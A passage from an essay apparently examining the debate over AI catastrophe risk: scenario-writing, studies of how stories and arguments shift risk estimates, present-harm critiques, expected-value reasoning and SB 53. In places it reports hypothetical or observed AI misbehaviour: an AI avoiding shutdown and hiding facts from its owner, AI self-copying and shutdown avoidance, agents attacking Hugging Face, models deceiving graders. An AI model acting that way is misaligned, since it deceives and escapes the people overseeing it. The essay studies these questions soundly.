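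Without a direct precedent, people have to choose a comparison, and their choice can largely decide the answer. Xing chooses the compass, books and computers, which worked out well. Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole and the "population bomb". He later noticed that an international treaty had largely dealt with the ozone hole, and that birth control, urbanisation and better food production had mostly defused the population bomb. He concluded that it is easy to mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". People who write catastrophe stories could make the same mistake. But governments dealt with the ozone hole because they believed the warnings, so the example offers skeptics little reassurance.

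### Writing better stories

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was an organised attempt to produce better examples. Participants wrote short histories of the future, asked others what seemed unrealistic, and revised until the objections subsided. The project covered safe outcomes as well as extinction. One aim was to check that people's abstract views about AI had at least one believable concrete version.

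AI Impacts ran two small workshops for the project. In *Vignettes workshop*, written while planning one of them, Kokotajlo (2021) gave "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of useful criticism. According to *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, people could also take part just by criticising the stories. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that *What 2026 Looks Like*, the forecast he wrote four years before *AI 2027*, must have started at the workshop.

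The method catches careless mistakes, but critics can also stop objecting because they are tired or all think alike. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios.

By the conjunction rule, adding a step to a story can't make it more likely, but replacing a weak step can. Suppose a critic gives one step a 20% chance, and the writer replaces it with two steps that have a 60% chance each. The new version is longer but more likely, because 60% of 60% is 36%. If the writer instead keeps the weak step and adds a plausible excuse for it, the story becomes less likely, even though it may read better.

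### Which stories do specialists believe?

Earlier surveys mostly asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe was, as *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that one had already happened and to say how. They wrote to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

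- a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
- several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "bang"
- AIs pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some influence, as in his "whimper"
- a war between humans becomes an existential catastrophe because of AI
- people deliberately misuse AI

No scenario came out clearly ahead. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about fair dice).

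These results help explain why Hinton had trouble on television. Someone who put the total risk at 10% and agreed with the median answers would give each named scenario little more than a 1% chance of happening. Any example they gave would therefore be one they thought very unlikely.

The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and specialists might answer differently now. The researchers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlap. The survey also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since all the respondents had to assume one.

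Since entering the field, 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile AI, even though it had received far more scrutiny than the others. The option with the highest median was "other". Some researchers described what they meant by it, but most of those scenarios had never appeared in public, so skeptics had no chance to examine them.

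## Does a vivid scenario improve people's judgement of the risk?

A vivid story about an AI catastrophe can change how likely the catastrophe seems, even if it teaches the listener no new facts about AI. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with elections, illnesses and diplomatic crises. People can overestimate a risk after hearing a vivid story about it, and can underestimate a risk that nobody can picture.

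### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress about the coming year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. By the conjunction rule, the second estimate should have been no higher than the first, but the geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

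Yudkowsky retells the experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*. In *Burdensome Details*, he advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and", and to cut their estimate by at least a factor of four when a prediction combines two details like these. Dividing by four would have lowered the second group's estimate to about 0.12%, just below the first group's. The same advice applies to his own nanotechnology story, which has far more than two details.

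Each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody contradicted themselves. A more charitable explanation is that the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that hadn't occurred to the first, in which case the first group's estimate may have been the worse one. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't settle which group was closer, because both had thought the events very unlikely.

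Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this kind of mistake much less often when a question asks for a number of cases out of 100 instead of a probability. Someone judging a takeover story could use this method by picturing 100 possible futures and counting those in which each step happens.

Even a story with no extra details can change expectations. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning, so the exercise can't have made both groups more accurate.

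### Symptoms that are hard to picture

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1985 experiment in which students read about a fictional disease. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease with easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine it with hard symptoms thought they were less likely to.

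Trying and failing to picture a risk can therefore leave people less worried than not trying at all. If this applies to AI, viewers who tried to follow Hinton's answer on *Newsnight* and couldn't may have come away less worried than if Derbyshire had never asked. That is a guess, because people have experience of illness but not of an AI takeover. The same effect might also help explain why gradual disempowerment gets so much less attention than robot armies. A slow shift in who governments listen to could be very serious, but like an inflamed liver, it gives people nothing to picture.

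### Eight weeks of argument

If stories can mislead people, long and careful discussion might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The other two skeptics and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields.

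For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows the median answers that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
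| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of very bad effects from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe barely converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than to the skeptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

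The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work this century. They disagreed about how quickly it would become far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

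Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The "very bad effects" in the table include extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The closer estimates make the skeptics look less dismissive than their 0.12% suggests, and some of them said that even a 1% risk would be high. But a government has much less reason to act this decade on a 30% chance spread over a thousand years than on a 20% chance before 2100.

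The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how a good crux might affect a skeptic who starts at 1%. If the skeptic gives the event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, the average is

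0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The average has to equal the starting estimate, because otherwise the skeptic would already have reason to change that estimate. So even a good crux leaves this skeptic far below 20%.

These skeptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face incident was at most a partial demonstration, because the agents apparently didn't resist shutdown.

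FRI studied only 22 people, chosen because they strongly disagreed, so others might be easier to persuade. It also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under an AI's permanent control wouldn't have counted.

### How AI researchers responded

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the researcher Vael Gates tried the arguments about AI risk on 97 machine-learning researchers in interviews. To illustrate the abstract argument, Gates described an AI that runs a company. The owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It also needs people's approval, so it gives them a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

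At some point in the interview, 55 of the 97 researchers accepted the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The same number accepted that such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut off. Those who disagreed often expected testing, human oversight or the normal course of development to solve the problem. Some of those who didn't want to work on the problem said they would need examples of such risks in current systems, much as Kaufman's skeptics had.

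Five or six months later, Gates sent a follow-up to most of them, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. That is a lot of influence for one conversation, but the question didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved. Researchers who hadn't accepted the first claim were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had. None of the 13 who had said they might be interested in working on alignment reported doing anything new.

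The interviews are more useful as a record of what researchers thought than as a measurement. Gates skipped some questions when a researcher seemed unlikely to be interested, and the answers were sorted into categories fairly roughly.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) drew on 42 of these interviews to write a survey that 111 AI experts answered. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and one that expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

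Field also asked about the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different final goals will tend to share intermediate ones. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think people overstate the risks, and Field suggests skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement.

The data only weakly support that suggestion. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also probably read more about AI safety. FRI's skeptics are a better test. They spent weeks on the arguments and could explain them, yet their median estimate hardly changed.

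### Do scenarios persuade people better than arguments?

In Field's survey, each expert rated nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. One came from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, another from an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third from a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

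Opinion shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance, and the vivid scenario had no clear advantage. Experts found Russell's passage the most convincing. One respondent dismissed the passage they had read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

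A live event seems to have had more influence. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered a survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) found in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the risk if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. Most respondents gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

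Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, which is a little worrying because they had spent only one evening listening to one speaker.

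The analysis had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. Soares co-wrote the analysis of his own talk. The event combined a talk with a debate, so it is impossible to tell whether a story or an argument changed people's answers. The median researcher in AI Impacts' large survey had given a far lower estimate. If that was closer to the truth, the event made the audience's estimates less accurate.

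Hearing opponents of equal standing may change the outcome. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate and about 64% afterwards. The debate had no control group either, and a shift that small could easily be noise.

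An online poll suggests the same. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a "small and scrappy" survey of Americans, with confusing results. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, people who saw counterarguments next to the arguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3%. The answers also depended on whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box, which makes such a small shift hard to interpret.

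### Feeling closer to a risk

Some of the best recent experiments on vivid stories are about subjects other than AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. A participant first describes their circumstances. An AI then writes the beginning of a story, such as one in which the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because research funding was cut. As the participant continues the story, the AI suggests concrete details.

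The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 people, and stated their hypotheses in advance. They compared the personal stories with a story by an expert and with AI-assisted writing about something unrelated. The table shows the personal stories' advantage over the expert's story in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Topic | How close the risk felt | Support for action |
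| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts to science funding | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A cyberattack on satellites | 0.38 | 0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.54 would move an average person to about the 71st percentile, and an increase of 0.16 to about the 56th. So the stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but had a much larger effect on opinions about satellites. The stories' effect on support for science funding, compared with that of the unrelated writing, could have been due to chance.

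The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, as they were at Harvard. It's hard to say which result would carry over to AI, because an AI catastrophe is as unfamiliar to most people as an attack on satellites, but AI policy is becoming as political as science funding.

In a climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters written as if by people living in 2050. The letters made them feel more empathy for those people but didn't detectably increase their support for climate policies or their donations.

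Telling people that a danger is near doesn't seem to have much effect either. In March 2024, researchers at UC Merced told people that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earlier dates weren't significantly more alarmed. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

A frightening story can also make people more hopeful. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study of 42 people in which a scenario about an AI-driven conflict between countries raised the average estimate that the US and China would pause AI development together from 13% to 19%. The sample is tiny, but writers hoping to frighten readers into action might want to check for this effect.

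Campaigners test messages for a different reason, which is to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with both conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. It starts with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moves to the Hugging Face incident, and ends with future catastrophe. Hearing about a real incident may make the catastrophe easier to imagine. But neither test measured whether people judged the risk more accurately afterwards, and a campaign could succeed even if they didn't.

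### Closer to the truth?

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers can measure how much people's estimates change but not whether they become more accurate. Nielsen compares this with physics. As a teenager he thought time dilation, the finding that moving clocks run slow, was obviously wrong, but the evidence eventually forced him to accept it. In arguments about AI risk, he sees few people change their minds about anything big, and he thinks those who do are usually swayed by friends who think differently. He considers this a fairly sensible response to weak evidence.

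FRI's participants expected to behave similarly. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. That's reasonable as long as somebody in the group examines the information instead of just following the other members.

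During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could check how accurately people judged a different kind of risk, because they had figures for the real risk of infection. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that people judged this risk better after an exercise that paired facts about it with imagined consequences. Unlike a story alone, the facts could correct both people who were too relaxed and people who were too frightened.

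Something similar might work for the early steps of an AI catastrophe. A writer could describe an AI cheating on a test, then give the UK AI Security Institute's figures for how often today's models try to. Readers who thought that models never cheat, or always do, would learn otherwise. No such figures exist for later steps, such as a treaty between two superintelligences.

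## Does a lack of examples justify putting nearer-term harms first?

Many skeptics argue that if nobody can give figures or examples to show how a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, governments and researchers should deal first with the harm AI is already doing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a case of such harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The remedy for this harm to patients was better testing. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in Epic's tests it was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out.

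Superintelligence hasn't harmed anyone yet, and experts don't agree on a remedy. Attention and money are limited, so skeptics conclude that both should go to harms that people can identify and reduce. This argument assumes that work on one kind of risk takes attention or money away from work on the other. It also assumes that a definite benefit should take priority over an uncertain one, even when the uncertain one is enormous.

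### The case for present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought such talk helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length, and disapprovingly, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

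The science writer Philip Ball also blames the industry in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology, and that society has let AI companies set the terms of the debate. He objects to the framing more than to anyone's probability estimates. A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Ball mentions that Hinton left Google to talk more freely about the dangers, so Hinton was probably not trying to promote Google's products.

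The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, has made a more specific complaint. In a 2024 paper on military AI, she and two colleagues argued that people had concentrated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had said too little about the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and finding targets. This version of the argument is more useful than *Nature*'s because it names the neglected work.

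### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a theory of how technology changes society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects, but over decades and with people in charge. Before a new ability can cause harm outside the laboratory, somebody has to build a product, and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. People can step in at each stage.

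On this view, no one would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. An AI that pretended to behave would be harder to catch, but they see deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and protect whatever the system might attack.

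If they're right, the most important risks are inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, because people and companies will cause these by using AI for their own ends. This is a stronger argument than pointing to the lack of examples. It gives a reason to expect that good examples don't exist, and critics can dispute its claim that people will have time to step in.

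*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this claim well, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so customers hadn't adopted it or changed how they worked. Hugging Face did shut the agents out, which shows that an outside company could respond, but the harm came before most of the stages at which people were supposed to step in.

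The guide also explains why its authors don't offer a scenario of their own. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a concrete scenario because they think such forecasting makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This fits their belief that the future depends on human choices, but skeptics who demand a concrete example may find the alternative equally short of detail.

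Nearer-term harms can be hard to foresee too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which hadn't happened on the scale they feared, while most observers were surprised that flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. So only harms that are already happening have the advantage of known victims, and a harm that might arrive in three years can be almost as speculative as a takeover.

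According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their argument is against aggressive safety laws aimed at future AI and doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage. Companies might prefer to overlook that limit.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because measurement can't reveal whether somebody will start one.

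The asteroid example helps the other side, perhaps more than intended. Astronomers took YR4 seriously and kept measuring it without waiting for an impact. They knew they had until 2032, but nobody knows how long researchers have to find out whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea of classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority.

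In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor failures and make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They object mainly to governments imposing restrictions before the research is conclusive.

### A small chance of a vast loss

Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He sums this up as "big bang, low bar". His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed to keep the chance of losing a shuttle to 1 in 100,000, but its engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI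 that might wipe out humanity.

The airline figure is hard to apply, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and nobody knows what the equivalent of one flight would be for a superintelligence. Price's principle is also only a reason to take a risk seriously, and doesn't determine how much people should spend on it.

An expected-value calculation tries to answer that by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 lives for certain or pay for a measure that removes a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone this century. If that risk is p, the expected number of lives saved by the second option is

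8,000,000,000 × p × 0.01

The Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12%, and the concerned group with 20%. If we treat those as chances of everyone dying, the measure saves an expected 96,000 lives using the skeptics' estimate and 16 million using the concerned group's. Its expected benefit exceeds the certain 1,000 lives whenever the chance of everyone dying is above about 1 in 80,000. So someone can accept the skeptics' probability and still disagree with their priorities.

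Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should make policy this way. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they described such numbers as speculation with a false air of precision. An insurer can base a probability on millions of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate one from the cards. For AI extinction, we have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help. The number would probably be tiny, but it would apply to today's systems and not the future ones people fear.

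A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* by arguing that published probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI progress. That's true, but being right about next year's models doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of extinction. Price makes a better argument, that people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

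Unreliable probabilities don't automatically favour the skeptics, either. In the calculation above, their 0.12% would have to be almost a hundred times too high before saving 1,000 lives for certain became the better choice. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the measure removes a hundredth of the risk, when it might do nothing or make things worse. If it had a 51% chance of lowering the risk by a hundredth and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be only a fiftieth as large.

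| Risk of extinction | Measure certain to help | 51% likely to help | 49% likely to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12% | 96,000 lives saved | 1,920 saved | 1,920 lost |
| 20% | 16 million saved | 320,000 saved | 320,000 lost |

A tiny change in a guess about whether the measure works turns a large expected benefit into a large expected harm. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it enlarges both the benefit and the harm.

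Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to worry about measures that backfire. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, those companies gain power, everyone relies on the same flawed models, and outside researchers can't study them properly. But if, as they argue, nobody can estimate these risks, then they can't be confident that restrictions would increase them.

Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Even 0.12% is thousands of times his airline limit.

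Narayanan and Kapoor also have a moral objection that better numbers wouldn't remove. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this is why many scholars opposed a 2024 AI safety bill in California. Their objection is a serious one to a ban, but much weaker when applied to funding research or asking companies to report accidents.

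### How long to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late to be useful. But they add that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about alien invasions. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building the AI that might pose this risk, which weakens the comparison.

Price uses *Challenger* to show what can happen when managers dismiss a warning. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets' rubber seals, had warned of a catastrophe months before. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, their own managers overruled them, and the launch went ahead. Boisjoly, however, had given NASA the kind of specific example that AI skeptics ask for, because he could name the part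 that would fail and the weather that would make it fail. His story is a good argument against ignoring experts, but it doesn't show how officials should respond to experts who can't say what will break. It also suggests that even a good example may not be enough to persuade officials to act.

Kaufman ended his *Superintelligence Risk Project* in September 2017 without taking a side on the question of priorities. Well-qualified researchers disagreed enormously even about what machine learning could already do, and he thought he would need to know much more about the field to judge between them. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had told him that people worried about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody was checking against real-world evidence.

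Kaufman did think some people should work on AI safety. He believed human-level AI was still a long way off, and that researchers could do the work a little more efficiently later, when they knew more about the systems. He therefore favoured slow, steady growth in the number of people working on it. He also noticed that many of the proposed measures didn't depend much on the exact probability of disaster, as long as disaster was likely enough to be worth preventing.

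His case for waiting depended on how far away the technology was, and much of it is now out of date. Researchers can now test systems that write code, deceive graders and work together, so Littman's complaint applies to much less of the field than it did. But nothing since then has shown how many people should work on safety, the question Kaufman found hardest.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) think the risk is real but badly described. In their view, warnings about loss of control mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable. These warnings include no guidance on what to do, so officials may decide to wait for clearer signs. Dubber and Lazar describe a more specific threat, autonomous cyberweapons that armed forces might build and release against each other's infrastructure. They propose international political measures, AI defences, and back-ups that let essential services run without computers.

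This threat doesn't require a superintelligence, and an official could start work on the back-ups tomorrow, so somebody like Forlini would find it much more satisfying than a story about diamond bacteria. But preparing for one specific danger helps against others only where the defences overlap. Manual controls at a water plant would be useful after almost any cyberattack, but they would do little against an AI that persuaded the government to hand over power.

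### Measures that serve both aims

Price asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, since the same laws and institutions will have to deal with both. This is a good answer for many measures. Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies by whether each would still help if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. The table applies their reasoning to a few examples.

| Measure | If AI stays under human control | If AI could become uncontrollable |
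| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and biological suppliers | Helps | Helps, unless AI can get round them |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Could make dangerous AI impossible to contain |
| Limits on who can build powerful AI | Concentrates power | Might contain dangerous AI |

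Governments can adopt the measures in the first two rows without deciding which risk comes first. They can't avoid the choice in the other two, because opening models up to everyone is the opposite of restricting them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work in those cases. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous.

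In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting the best models gains only a few months, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. They would rather protect likely targets. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but it eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

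They say governments neglect these defences because protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, while restricting a few AI companies may need only an order from the president. They had also yet to see concrete federal action on measures both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. This weakens the claim that concern about superintelligence is taking resources from present problems, as does the fact that hospitals had poor defences against hackers long before anyone at Anthropic predicted an AI catastrophe.

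### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Political scientists have tested one version of that claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

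Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big an impact each would have. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The last study was the largest, with 4,800 people.

| Rating | Earlier study | Last study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
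| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Could be chance, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the drop of 0.42, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger study. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

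Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about the two kinds of risk shouldn't be "either-or". The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

That is too strong, because the participants didn't have to give anything up. Someone can rate both biased software and human extinction at nine out of ten, but time a legislator spends on one bill can't go to another. Skeptics such as *Nature*'s editors and Khlaaf are mostly concerned with journalists, officials and funders, and the experiments didn't measure how these groups divide their time or money. They also measured opinions after a handful of headlines, not years of coverage.

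The impact ratings may also be too coarse to show small changes in people's priorities. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate risks, so a ten-point scale apparently can't capture the difference between misinformation and the end of humanity.

### How laws define a catastrophe

Legislators can't write "some wrong goal" into a law, so they have had to choose specific harms. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of the following:

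- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law's threshold of fifty people is low enough that legislators can support it without settling the argument about extinction. Even a legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can vote for it, because an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital network doesn't require superintelligence.

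The law's precise definition excludes many of the present harms that skeptics care about, along with the slowest catastrophes. Biased hiring software and most job losses fall outside it because no single incident would kill 50 people or destroy property worth a billion dollars. Gradual disempowerment does too, because it doesn't happen in a single incident.

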